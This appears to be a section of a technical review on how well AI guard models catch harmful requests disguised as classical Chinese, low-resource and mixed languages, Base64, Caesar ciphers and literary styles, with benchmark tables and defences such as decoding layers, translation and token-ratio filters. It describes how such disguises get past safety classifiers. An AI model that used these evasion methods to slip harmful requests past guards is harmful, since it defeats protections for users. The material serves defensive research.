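Literary style also helps harmful requests get past main models. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) extended earlier work on poetry by rewriting harmful tasks in styles drawn from the humanities. The attack success rate across 31 frontier models rose from 3.8% to 55.8%. There is much less evidence on guards, and the 13 techniques that Waibl and colleagues used in BELLS-O include neither slang nor verse.

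The best data on guards is for classical Chinese, the terse and heavily allusive literary language of older texts. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a 1.7B guard that the security company Sangfor runs for its customers in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*. They tested it and several open guards on 1,039 harmful and 898 harmless requests in classical Chinese, drawn mainly from customer traffic. They also generated 500 more harmful requests with an automated attack.

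The second set has no harmless requests, so precision is always 100% and the detection rate follows directly from F1:

detection rate = F1 / (2 − F1)

The last column of the table uses this formula.

| Guard | F1 on customer traffic | Detection rate on generated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.93 | 44% |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 0.89 | 66% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.59 | 55% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.40 | 9% |
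| Sangfor's guard, before training on this style | 0.73 | 60% |
| Sangfor's guard, after training on this style | 0.97 | 89% |

Qwen3Guard 8B had the best score of the open guards on customer traffic but missed more than half of the generated attacks. A developer who looked only at the customer traffic score would trust the model too much.

Ming and colleagues don't give separate error rates for the open guards on customer traffic, and a guard can have a high F1 while making many errors of one kind. On role-play requests, for example, Sangfor's original guard had an F1 of 0.84 even though it flagged 67% of the harmless ones.

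The classical Chinese training data came from about 4,000 generated requests, half harmful and half harmless. It included every request that the guard got wrong or was unsure about, plus some of the easier ones. Given the number of requests in the customer set, an F1 of 0.97 means the retrained guard flagged at most about 8% of harmless requests and missed at most about 7% of harmful ones.

Sangfor's guard therefore reached low error rates on both harmful and harmless text, which Oblakov and colleagues couldn't achieve with HiveTraceGuard-Pro on their hardest transformations. Sangfor's guard is nearly three times as large, and it was being trained on a single style that it had handled badly before. HiveTraceGuard-Pro had already been trained on most of its transformations when its further rounds began, so it had probably already made the easiest improvements.

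## Low-resource languages and mixed-language requests

Millions of people speak Zulu, whereas few write to chatbots in classical Chinese. Most people who write to a chatbot in Zulu want ordinary help. A developer might reject all Base64 messages, but rejecting all Zulu messages would shut these users out, so the guard model has to understand what they are asking.

Unlike Base64, translation has no exact inverse, so two good translators may produce different English versions of a Zulu sentence, one more threatening than the other. Some models can still judge requests in low-resource languages. In BELLS-O, the typical generalist caught most of the harmful ones, while the typical jailbreak detector missed most.

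### Three causes of error

The simplest cause is weak understanding of the language. If a guard catches a request in English but misses an accurate translation, more training text in the translation's language should help.

A guard may also lack local knowledge. Even if it interprets every word of a request correctly, it may fail to recognise that the request breaks a religious taboo, or that an alarming phrase is a common joke. Writing the same request in English doesn't solve this problem, and training data translated from English rarely includes the missing knowledge.

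Finally, the test may contain bad translations. If a translator accidentally makes a harmful request harmless, a guard is right to let it through, but the test counts this as a miss.

### Separating language from culture

Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, built a test that separates the effects of language and culture. It covers Indonesian, Malay, Burmese, Thai, Tamil, Tagalog and Vietnamese, and pairs every item with an English version. It has three parts:

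- **General harms.** The team took 600 items from English safety datasets, translated them with Google's system and had fluent speakers correct the results.
- **Local topics.** Native speakers wrote clearly safe and clearly harmful prompts about subjects such as festivals and landmarks.
- **Local taboos.** These prompts ask for content that promotes things people shouldn't do in a particular country. An invented example would be a travel article encouraging visitors to pat strangers on the head in Thailand.

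The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarise how well a guard ranks harmful items above harmless ones across all thresholds. A perfect ranking scores 100, and a random one scores about the percentage of items that are harmful. The "regional" columns average the scores for the seven languages.

| Guard | General: English | General: regional | Topics: English | Topics: regional | Taboos: English | Taboos: regional |
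|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 93.9 | 90.4 | 97.3 | 95.7 | 56.7 | 47.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 92.6 | 84.6 | 94.6 | 84.7 | 46.0 | 32.4 |
| PolyGuard 8B | 93.0 | 88.3 | 98.2 | 95.4 | 53.3 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1 | 90.6 | 96.3 | 95.3 | 55.0 | 45.9 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 86.0 | 83.2 | 97.2 | 95.3 | 52.2 | 55.7 |

In each part, the models scored 5 or 6 points lower on average in regional languages than in English. Tamil and Burmese were the hardest. Scores were about 36 points lower on local taboos than on general harms, and the drop was almost the same in English. The guards did well on local topics when the intent was clear, so local names and places weren't the difficulty.

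Some of that 36-point drop probably comes from the scoring. Annotators often disagreed about taboos, such as criticism of Thailand's royal family, and Tasawong and colleagues labelled such items "sensitive". They counted sensitive requests as safe, which lowers the share of harmful items and therefore the score a random ranking would get. For replies, they counted sensitive items as harmful, and the drop was only 21 points, which is still far larger than the drop from changing language.

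Telling a model to consider local norms helps only if the model knows them. On taboo requests in regional languages, this instruction raised Gemma-SEA-LION 27B's score by 7.3 points but lowered GPT-4o's by 1.5 and Llama 3.3 70B's by 2.7. Gemma-SEA-LION was trained on much more Southeast Asian text.

Developers can fix some misses with less work by lowering the threshold at which a guard flags a message. Tasawong and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma had their best F1 scores with a harm probability threshold of roughly 0.1, well below the usual 0.5. A lower threshold also causes more false alarms, so developers should set it using harmless messages in the same language.

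### Local speech in Singapore

Singlish, an everyday language in Singapore, is based on English and borrows from Malay, Hokkien and Tamil. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduces RabakBench, a test built from 1,341 Singlish texts. Most came from local web forums, and some of these were rewritten as instructions to a chatbot. Three language models, first checked against six human annotators, labelled each text by majority vote.

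GPT-4o mini then translated the texts into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Ordinary translation systems often tone down abuse, so the team gave the model example translations that language professionals had chosen or written to keep the abuse intact. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

| Guard | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 |
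| Llama Guard 4 12B | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 54.8 | 53.1 | 52.8 | 46.8 |
| WildGuard 7B | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 |

WildGuard shows the effect of weak language understanding most clearly. It did nearly as well as the best guards on Singlish, but its Tamil score means it caught only about 1% of the harmful texts.

The high scores are harder to interpret. Since 76.6% of the texts are unsafe, a guard that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 87, higher than any score in the table. Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard probably do much better than that guard on harmless texts, but we can't confirm that from F1. Llama Guard 4's surprisingly good result in Tamil could mean that it understands Tamil or that it flags more Tamil text of every kind.

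The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Llama Guard 3, because Chua and colleagues generated about a fifth of the texts by searching for ones that five existing moderation systems, including Llama Guard 3, misjudged.

Local idioms cause false alarms as well as misses. Singlish speakers express frustration by talking about jumping onto the train tracks. The human annotators recognised the exaggeration, but most of the guards flagged it as a serious risk of self-harm. A literal translation into English would keep the alarming words but lose the clue that the speaker is exaggerating.

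### African languages

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight guards in ten African languages. It started with English queries by experts in six African countries, including health workers, teachers and lawyers. For each query, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules on how a chatbot should respond in that country. Two other models wrote one conversation that followed the rules and one that broke them. Google Translate produced the African-language versions.

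The guards had to find the conversations that broke the rules. The table gives their F1 scores with everything in English, with only the conversation translated, and with both the conversation and the rules translated. Abdullahi and colleagues list Nemotron Safety Guard v3 as CultureGuard, after the method NVIDIA used to train it.

| Guard | All English | African conversation, English rules | All African |
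|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| DynaGuard 8B | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| NeMoGuard 8B | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Only the gpt-oss-safeguard models and DynaGuard accept rules from the developer. The other guards use fixed harm categories, and a conversation can break a local rule without falling into any of them. This probably explains why several of these guards did badly even in English, so the change between columns is a better measure of the effect of language than the scores themselves.

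About half of the conversations probably break a rule, because the team generated them in pairs, so a guard that flagged everything would score 67. Only DynaGuard and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard scored higher than that when all the text was in an African language. A lower score is a poor result for a model meant to protect users, though it doesn't make the guard useless.

The 120B version of gpt-oss-safeguard lost nearly 30 points when the rules were translated too. Abdullahi and colleagues suggest that intensive safety training tied it too closely to English, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the ordinary gpt-oss models show a similar pattern without that training. On all-African text, the ordinary 120B model scored 64.6 and the 20B model 75.4. Developers using either size of gpt-oss-safeguard should probably write their rules in English, though DynaGuard did better with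 translated ones.

General-purpose models again did well. Llama 3.3 70B scored higher with English rules than any other system (87.6), and DeepSeek 3.1 scored highest on all-African text (80.6).

Error rates varied widely by language. When everything was translated, the models included in a breakdown by language misjudged 24% of Swahili conversations and 44% of Nyanja ones. There were only 39 Nyanja conversations, so the true error rate for Nyanja could easily be 10 points higher or lower.

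### Mistranslated test items

Nyanja had so few conversations because Abdullahi and colleagues discarded many translations. They scored each translation automatically and had a native speaker check 20 pairs in each of four languages. Translations that scored above 70% seemed to preserve meaning reliably, so they dropped any pair in which the rules or the conversation scored lower. This removed 1,265 of 3,572 pairs, including every pair in Tumbuka, a language spoken in Malawi.

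The translated rules were often much worse than the conversations. In Igbo, conversations averaged 92% and rules 43%. Some of the guards' trouble with translated rules may therefore come from translation errors that the filter didn't remove. The 70% cut-off is also based on one reader per language, and nobody checked it in the other six languages that stayed in the test.

Human translations can still contain errors. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) examined MultiJail, a widely used set of 315 prompts in ten languages that its creators present as natively translated. Native speakers reviewed the Chinese, Thai and Bengali versions and found notable problems in 11% of the translations, including a request to hot-wire a car that had become a request to warm a car.

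These errors probably distort a few results badly but don't explain the general pattern. Translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in how much harder a prompt was for chat models in another language than in English. Some accurate translations also caused trouble. Native speakers reviewed 30 perfectly translated prompts with unusually large differences in difficulty from English, and judged that 12 had a cultural or conceptual mismatch. Some referred to American institutions, and others sounded less threatening in the new language.

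The English prompts have problems too. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 as benign or mostly harmless, including a question about how to stop criminals from using one's credit card. A guard is right to pass such a question in any language.

### Mixed-language requests

Many bilingual people switch languages within a sentence, which linguists call code-switching. For example, "The dog sedang tidur" is half English and half Malay. While developing PolyGuard, Kumar and colleagues tested guards on CSRT, a collection of mixed-language attack prompts, and on a mixed-language version of Aegis. The table gives the guards' F1 scores.

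| Guard | CSRT: English | CSRT: mixed | Aegis: English | Aegis: translated | Aegis: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard 8B | 95.2 | 90.0 | 87.0 | 81.2 | 83.8 |
| PolyGuard 0.5B | 94.4 | 84.1 | 84.7 | 72.9 | 80.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 79.7 | 79.8 | 67.4 | 62.2 | 66.9 |
| MD-Judge | 91.2 | 50.0 | 83.0 | 42.5 | 74.1 |

On Aegis, mixed text was easier than fully translated text for all four guards. MD-Judge, which learned mainly from English data, scored 31 points higher on the mixed version. The remaining English words may have been enough to reveal the subject. WildGuard's good result on Singlish and near-total failure on Tamil fit the same explanation.

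Mixing languages still greatly reduced MD-Judge's performance on CSRT. The loss probably depends on which languages the text combines and whether the important words stay in a language the guard handles well. Someone trying to evade the guard could translate exactly those words, which a person chatting naturally has no reason to do.

CSRT consists of attacks, so its scores say little about false alarms on harmless mixed messages.

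### Training on translated and natural text

Some defences avoid training a guard in many languages. X-Guard translates text into English before classifying it, and OmniGuard uses a larger model's internal representations. Other defences train the guard on examples in more languages.

PolyGuard is a set of general-purpose models fine-tuned on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages. About 1.47 million came from WildGuardMix, an English safety dataset translated with two open translation models. Each translation kept the label of its English original. Another 430,000 came from real conversations between people and chatbots, which GPT-4o labelled.

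Three people reviewed each of 50 examples per language to check the translations. They rated the quality 81 out of 100 on average, and their majority verdict on whether a text was harmful almost always stayed the same after translation. Individual reviewers agreed with one another much less often.

Adding real conversations to the translated training data improved the 7B version only slightly. Its average F1 on outside multilingual tests rose from 74.6 to 74.9, and its detection rate on a separate collection of toxic and unsafe text rose from 79.8% to 81.3%. Training on real conversations alone gave a much lower F1 on PolyGuard's own test, 64.7 compared with 85.0 for translations alone. But that test consists of translated WildGuardMix items, so it favours a guard trained on the same kind of data.

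Removing the worst translations from the training data didn't reliably help either. Translation errors that would spoil a test item may do little harm among a million training examples.

### Adapting examples to a culture

NVIDIA's method for Nemotron Safety Guard v3 tries to supply some of the local knowledge that translation leaves out. Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *CultureGuard*, describe four steps that turn an English safety dataset into data for eight more languages:

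1. A language model separates examples tied to a particular culture, about a quarter of the total, from general ones.
2. Another model rewrites the cultural examples for each target region. A request about an American Social Security card, for instance, becomes one about an Indian Aadhaar card. Four models then vote on whether the new version is safe, and the team keeps it only if the verdict matches the original label.
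3. Google Translate converts all the examples into the target language.
4. The team translates each example back into English and discards it if its safety label has changed. A language model also rejects the poorest translations.

The team also added translated jailbreaks, for a total of 386,661 examples. Plain translation and filtering gave an average F1 of 81.7 on multilingual tests. Cultural adaptation raised the score to 82.8, and adding the jailbreaks and final quality filtering raised it to 84.2. PolyGuard scored 83.1 with about five times as much data.

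Cultural adaptation therefore added only about one point. One reason may be that the vote in step 2 removes any example that becomes more or less harmful in its new setting, and local knowledge matters most in those cases. The rewriting also takes place in English, so the guard can't learn idioms from it that exist only in the target language.

In a test covering 17 languages, a guard trained on English and Hindi had an F1 of 79.1 for requests. Adding Arabic and Japanese to the training data raised it to 84.3, but going from four languages to twelve added only another point. Joshi and colleagues conclude that training on a moderately varied set of languages is enough for the guard to work in languages it hasn't trained on.

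The African results both support and limit that conclusion. NeMoGuard, the English-trained predecessor of Nemotron Safety Guard v3, uses the same base model. In the UbuntuGuard test, NeMoGuard scored 1.4 on all-African text and version 3 scored 67.0, although none of version 3's nine training languages is from sub-Saharan Africa. Some of the gain must come from something other than multilingual training, because the English score also rose by 50 points. A guard that flagged everything would also score 67.0 on the all-African text.

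### Choosing a few languages to stand for a hundred

Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, rely more on transfer between languages. They trained their guard on 13 languages, but it supports 100. They started with XLM-R, an older model pre-trained on text in 100 languages. XLM-R represents each sentence as a list of numbers, and sentences in related languages tend to get similar lists.

The researchers translated MultiJail into all 100 languages and averaged the lists for each language. A clustering program sorted the languages into eight groups, and the researchers picked one or two well-resourced languages from each group. They translated about 30,000 labelled safety examples into those languages and fine-tuned XLM-R to label text safe or unsafe.

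The larger CREST model, with about 0.5 billion parameters, had an average F1 of 86.3 in English. In eleven low-resource languages outside the training set, its average F1 ranged from 82.6 in Icelandic to 86.3 in Javanese. In a separate experiment, training on Hindi worked about as well for Sindhi (86.1) as training on Sindhi itself (85.6).

These averages may make CREST look better than it is. On JailbreakBench, where flagging everything would score 67, the larger model scored 71.5 in Hausa and 68.6 in Thai. The smaller model, the only one Bansal and Mishra have released, scored 66.4 and 62.4.

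It also isn't clear how much the clustering contributes. A guard trained on Hindi did better on Indian languages than one trained on Chinese, and the reverse was true for East and Southeast Asian languages. But a guard trained on both did best on both groups. In their main experiments, Bansal and Mishra don't compare their 13 languages with 13 chosen more simply, such as by number of speakers.

The non-English versions of the main tests are machine translations, like the training data, so both may lack the same kinds of natural speech. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a test with region-specific safety labels, the larger CREST model scored 56.8 and PolyGuard scored 75.7.

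### Writing regional data from scratch

For *SEA-Guard* (2026), Tasawong's team had language models write new examples about Southeast Asian life instead of translating English ones. Local details matter because advice that suits one country can be inappropriate in another. During Songkran, the new year festival, for example, people bathe statues of the Buddha at the start of the celebrations in Myanmar but at the end in Thailand.

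A program picks a country, a topic, a type of request and a safety level. One model writes guidelines for that combination, similar to instructions for a human annotator. Another model plays a local person of a given age and sex and follows the guidelines to write the request in English and the local language. Four models then write replies.

To label each example, a model scores it ten times on a five-point scale from safe (0) to harmful (1), and the program averages the scores. If six scores are "harmful" and four are "sensitive" (0.5), the average is 0.8. Anything above 0.66 counts as harmful and anything below 0.33 as safe. Averaging captures uncertainty that a single score would hide.

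The team then removed examples that a simple word-counting program could classify with confidence, because a guard might learn to rely on the same superficial clues. That left 870,000 examples per language. Native speakers checked a sample and found that 80% had correct labels and good writing. Another 12% had correct labels but weaker writing. Most of the poor examples were in Burmese.

On local taboos in regional languages, the 12B SEA-Guard had an AUPRC of 61.7, compared with 47.6 for Qwen3Guard 8B and 59.4 for ShieldGemma 27B, which had no region-specific training. The SEA-Guard team also created the test, so its views on which topics matter may have shaped both the training data and the questions. Outside researchers would need to test SEA-Guard to establish how well it handles taboos in general.

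The regional data didn't weaken the guard on ordinary harms. SEA-Guard 12B scored 93.6 on general requests in regional languages, ahead of Qwen3Guard 8B's 91.0. In early experiments, however, adding general safety data to the training set made the guard worse on cultural topics. A developer may have to choose whether errors on general requests or on cultural topics matter more.

### Qwen3Guard's 119 languages

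Qwen3Guard is claimed to support 119 languages and dialects. Outside tests back this up for some large Asian languages, but not for most African ones. It had the most consistent scores across the four languages in RabakBench, and it lost only 3.5 points on general harms when Tasawong and colleagues switched from English to Southeast Asian languages.

In UbuntuGuard, by contrast, its F1 fell from 63.7 in English to 30.3 when the conversations were in African languages and the rules in English. The unfamiliar task can explain the low English score, but probably not the further drop. Abdullahi and colleagues note that the multilingual guards they tested, including Qwen3Guard, weren't explicitly trained on African languages. Africa has more than 2,000 languages, so even a list of 119 leaves out most of them.

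### When English is the weak point

Zhang, Patel and colleagues found that 22 of the 61 closed-model configurations they tested gave harmful answers more often in English than in the low-resource languages tested. The configurations came from five families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek). The researchers sent each MultiJail prompt ten times in each of ten languages and collected 1.9 million replies.

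The study concerns chat models' own refusals, which its title calls "guardrails", rather than separate guard models. The configurations aren't independent, because they are 16 models run with different sampling settings. Grok accounts for 16 of the 22, DeepSeek for four and Claude for two. GPT models often showed the expected pattern, with their highest failure rates in Swahili or Javanese.

Grok's reversal was large. Versions without reasoning gave harmful answers to 35.4% of the English prompts and 18.8% of the Bengali ones. Failure to understand Bengali seems to explain little of this gap. A check found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2% of the replies, and correcting for these changed the failure rates by less than a percentage point.

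To separate the possible causes, the researchers used a statistical model from educational testing, which treats each chat model as a student and each prompt as an exam question:

P(safe reply) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here θ is the chat model's general safety, and δ adjusts this for a particular language. The term β is the prompt's difficulty in English, γ is the language's general difficulty, and τ is any extra difficulty that prompt has in that language. The factor α sets how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones, and σ converts the result into a probability.

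In an invented example, a model with θ = 1 has a 73% chance of replying safely when α = 1 and everything else is zero. If the prompt is harder in Bengali (τ = 1), the chance falls to 50%. If the model is safer in Bengali (δ = 1) and the prompt is no harder, the chance rises to 88%. Outside English, δ was mostly positive for Grok and mostly negative for GPT and Claude.

Bengali text is scarcer than English text for every developer, yet the difference between the two languages is reversed in some model families. A shortage of training text therefore can't explain the difference by itself, and how each company trains its models to refuse must matter too. The researchers don't know the exact mechanism.

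The reversal also depends on the prompts. On a second test set, XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations were again least safe in English, but this group included eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok ones. Low-resource languages still caused particular trouble. After allowing for each language's general difficulty, 44% of the prompts were harder in Javanese than in English and 34% were harder in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages.

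Zhang, Patel and colleagues didn't test open models, which seem to be safer in English more often than the models they did test. Joshi and colleagues found that most of the open models they tested were safer in English, though Gemma 3 27B was safer in other languages (93.1% safe replies, against 90.8% in English). Guards sometimes do worse in English too. For example, PolyGuard's F1 on UbuntuGuard was slightly lower in English than in African languages.

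A reversal like Grok's also means that a harmful request the guard misses is less likely to get a harmful answer in Bengali than in English. If a guard missed 10% of harmful requests in English and 40% in Bengali, and the main model answered the missed requests at Grok's rates, about 3.5% of the English requests and 7.5% of the Bengali ones would get harmful answers. If the guard missed only 15% in Bengali, the Bengali figure would drop to 2.8%, below the English one.

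## Decoding, translating or flagging text before the guard reads it

A developer who can't retrain a guard can add a normalisation layer that decodes, translates or cleans each message before the guard reads it, so that a guard trained on plain English receives plain English.

### Tracing a sentence through DecipherGuard

The team behind *DecipherGuard* was working on a customer chatbot for Transurban, a toll-road operator. They put a decoding layer in front of Llama Guard 3 8B and also fine-tuned the guard. The layer works in a fixed order:

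1. It tries to decode the whole message as Base64. If that produces readable text, the guard gets the text.
2. If not, a language detector identifies the language. If it is Zulu, Google Translate turns the message into English.
3. If it isn't Zulu, the layer shifts every letter along the alphabet by 0 to 25 places until the detector recognises English.

All four of these messages should reach the guard as "The dog is asleep":

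| Message | Base64 step | Language step | Caesar step |
|---|---|---|---|
| `VGhlIGRvZyBpcyBhc2xlZXA=` | Decodes | Not needed | Not needed |
| Inja ilele | Fails | Zulu, so translates | Not needed |
| `Gur qbt vf nfyrrc` | Fails | Not Zulu | English at shift 13 |
| The dog is asleep | Fails | Not Zulu | English at shift 0 |

The third message becomes `Hvs rcu wg ogzssd` after one shift and `Iwt sdv xh phatte` after two, and stays meaningless until the thirteenth.

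The layer handles whole messages, so it would probably miss a Base64 string inside an English sentence. The surrounding words make Base64 decoding fail, the detector classifies the message as English, and the string reaches the guard unchanged. *Reflex-Guard* searches for Base64 passages within a message, decodes them and marks them with the word "DECODED". But many ordinary words are also valid Base64. The lower-case word "test", for example, decodes to three bytes that aren't readable text, so the program needs a further check before it replaces anything.

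The published pseudocode also gives no output for a message that never looks English, such as one in French. A developer would have to add a rule that passes the original message to the guard.

### How much of the gain comes from decoding

The test used 1,879 harmful requests, each disguised in ten ways. Three of the disguises were Base64, the Caesar cipher and Zulu, and the other seven used templates or program code. The table gives detection rates for the three that the layer can reverse.

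| Transformation | Llama Guard 3 8B | DecipherGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 2.55% | 98.74% |
| Caesar cipher | 4.84% | 84.91% |
| Zulu | 32.73% | 76.33% |

The low starting figures for Base64 and the Caesar cipher are credible because they match the near-zero rates that Zhang and colleagues measured in *Unread or Unenforced?* for the same guard on ciphers.

The right-hand column combines the effects of decoding and fine-tuning. *DecipherGuard* also reports results for each part separately, averaged over all ten disguises:

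| Version | Harmful flagged | Plain harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 57.65% | 0.1% |
| With the decoding layer | 76.23% | 0.1% |
| With fine-tuning | 92.31% | 0.9% |
| With both | 94.05% | 1.1% |

The false-positive rates in the last column follow from a combined score that the paper gives for each version:

score = √(detection rate × (1 − false-positive rate))

The full system has a score of 0.9644 and a detection rate of 0.9405. Squaring the score and dividing by the detection rate gives a true-negative rate of 0.989, so the false-positive rate is about 1.1%.

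The layer alone raised average detection by 18.58 points. If the whole gain came from the three disguises it can reverse, detection on those rose from about 13% to about 75%. Decoding could not have achieved much more, because Llama Guard 3 caught only 81.64% of the same requests in plain English. The 98.74% detection rate on Base64 must therefore be partly due to the fine-tuning.

The fine-tuning result is more worrying. The fine-tuned guard averaged 92.31% over all ten disguises, so even if it caught every request in the other seven, it must have flagged at least 74% of the encoded and translated requests, with no decoder in front of it. Orgad and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B, the model this guard is built on, can't decode Base64. The fine-tuning used 940 examples from the same ten attacks, all labelled "unsafe", so the guard had probably learned that text in these forms is unsafe.

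The test couldn't reveal that tendency, because its 2,000 harmless prompts were ordinary instructions in plain text. On top of fine-tuning, the layer added only 1.74 points of detection, but it may also have prevented some false positives, though nobody measured this. The guard receives a harmless Base64 message as plain text, so it can't flag the message for being encoded.

The results also apply only to disguises that the developers had prepared for. The layer reverses only the three transformations in the test. It does not decode Morse code, and Zulu is the only language it translates.

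The decoding layer added only 37.7 milliseconds to the guard's 333, almost all of it for the Caesar shifts. The half-millisecond figure for Zulu almost certainly leaves out the wait for an online translation, because it is a median over a test set in which fewer than one prompt in ten was in Zulu. Using Google Translate also sends users' messages to an outside company, and avoiding that is one reason to run a guard locally.

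### When decoding makes a guard worse

A general-purpose model can replace the fixed list of decoders. In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang and colleagues told the main model to restate each request in one or two plain sentences and not to answer it. The guard then judged the restatement. This method doesn't require anyone to maintain a list of ciphers, and if the main model can't read a disguised request, it can't usefully answer it either.

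They tested five guards against eleven disguises, including Base64, formal logic, program code and six kinds of image. An attack succeeded if any of the eleven versions of a request drew a harmful answer. They ran each guard alone, then on the restated text, and then on the text both before and after restatement. In the last setup, the guard blocked the request if either version looked unsafe. The table gives the results for three of the guards, with Qwen2.5-VL 7B as the main model.

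| Guard | Attacks succeeding: alone | Restated | Both versions | Harmless refused: alone | Restated | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 77% | 68% | 43% | 48% | 62% | 83% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 75% | 68% | 50% | 49% | 62% | 83% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66% | 78% | 49% | 29% | 33% | 36% |

Llama Guard 3 blocked 94% of harmful requests written in a program-code template, but only 21% of them after restatement. Some of the original blocks were reactions to the template, since the guard also flagged most harmless requests written in it. But restatement also made the harmful requests harder for the other guards to detect. Guards blocked 97.4% of the same requests in their original plain wording and only 18% to 27% of the restated versions, so the restatements must have lost much of what made the requests recognisable as harmful.

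Checking both versions reduced successful attacks for every guard but also blocked more harmless requests. Across two main models, none of the 30 combinations kept successful attacks at or below 40% while refusing fewer than 70% of harmless requests.

Those refusal rates would be lower in ordinary use, because the harmless prompts came from a set designed to sound harmful. The main model refused 25.8% of them even without a guard. More than half the disguises were images, so the overall figures are weak evidence about text ciphers alone. With WildGuard, restatement actually reduced refusals of harmless text, from 79% to 68%.

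Another weakness of this design is that the main model answers the original message after the guard approves the restatement. If the restatement is wrong, the guard has approved a request the user didn't make. A developer could send the restatement to the main model instead, but then a user who wants help with the encoded string itself would get a poor answer.

### Translating before judging

*X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) extends the approach from one language to 132. A detector sends English text straight to a 3-billion-parameter guard, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Text in any other language first goes through mBART-50, a translation model that originally translated 49 languages into English. If a message contains questions in several languages, the system translates them one at a time.

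They suspected that ordinary translation models had been trained on too little harmful text to translate it well. So they used Google's system to translate about 39,000 replies from safety datasets into all 132 languages, and trained mBART-50 to translate them back. The average BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 22.6 to 39.7 for languages the model already covered and from 3.6 to a still low 19.1 for new ones.

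To test the whole system, Upadhayay and Behzadan took 500 harmful and harmless model replies and translated them into the other languages.

| Language | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96% | 1% | +0.95 |
| All other languages | 65% | 23% | +0.42 |

The guard reads English in both cases, so most of the difference must come from translation. Bad translations make harmful text look harmless and harmless text look harmful.

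A simple model shows how translation errors affect the verdict. Suppose that a share *k* of translations keep the meaning, and that the verdict on the rest has nothing to do with the original text. Then:

harm gap after translation = *k* × harm gap in English

With the figures above, *k* is 0.42/0.95, or about 44%. Real translation errors are often partial, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows that even a nearly perfect English guard can't make up for a weak translator.

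Translation doesn't always help in widely used languages either. The table compares X-Guard's accuracy with that of Llama Guard 3 8B, which reads the original text.

| Language | X-Guard | Llama Guard 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 85.0% | 72.8% |
| German | 82.8% | 79.0% |
| Portuguese | 81.6% | 80.2% |
| Thai | 81.0% | 75.0% |
| Italian | 73.1% | 80.4% |
| Spanish | 70.8% | 80.6% |
| French | 70.4% | 87.2% |

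Meta lists all seven languages as supported by Llama Guard 3. Translating first can reduce accuracy in languages a guard already handles well, such as French. Translation was more useful for messages that combined questions in languages such as Nepali, Persian and Vietnamese. X-Guard judged 83 of 100 such messages correctly, compared with 62 for Llama Guard 3.

These results may still overstate X-Guard's performance. Google's system produced both the translator's training data and the foreign-language test items, so the test resembles the training data more closely than real messages would. Upadhayay and Behzadan acknowledge that their system struggles with slang and idiom and call it a proof of concept.

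Evidence from text written by people is more encouraging. *Translate, then Detect* (Bell, Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) used human-labelled toxic and hateful posts in 17 languages to compare classifiers that read the original language with translation into English followed by an English classifier. The best translation system did better in 13 of 16 languages when no classifier had trained on similar data, but translation did better in only three of seven when one had. The classifiers were small, older models, and abusive posts differ from harmful requests, so the results may not carry over to current guards.

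Bell and colleagues also found that translation helped more in languages with plenty of online text and good translation systems, which are the languages where developers need it least. General-purpose models sometimes refused to translate toxic text, leaving the guard with no translation to classify. Extra training on translation reduced the refusals but could make detection less accurate in low-resource languages.

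### Characters per token

Another approach makes no attempt to recover the meaning and only checks whether the text looks unusual. In *Broken-Token*, Zychlinski and Kainan use the fact that tokenisers split encoded text into short pieces:

characters per token = number of characters / number of tokens

If the result is below a threshold, the filter flags the text. With the illustrative token splits from earlier, the sentence about the dog gives these values:

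| Form | Characters | Tokens | Characters per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 17 | 4 | 4.25 |
| Base64 | 24 | 14 | 1.71 |
| Caesar, shift of 13 | 17 | 10 | 1.70 |
| Leetspeak | 17 | 11 | 1.55 |

The best thresholds ranged from 2.69 for Qwen 3's tokeniser to 2.92 for GPT-4o's. Zychlinski and Kainan tested them on nearly 20,000 English prompts in plain text, Base64, binary, leetspeak, a Caesar cipher and reversed spelling. The filter distinguished plain text from each altered form with at least 99.1% accuracy. With GPT-4o's tokeniser, it could have wrongly flagged at most about 0.8% of the plain prompts. Zychlinski and Kainan chose the thresholds on the same prompts, but this probably made little difference because they had only one number to set and so much data.

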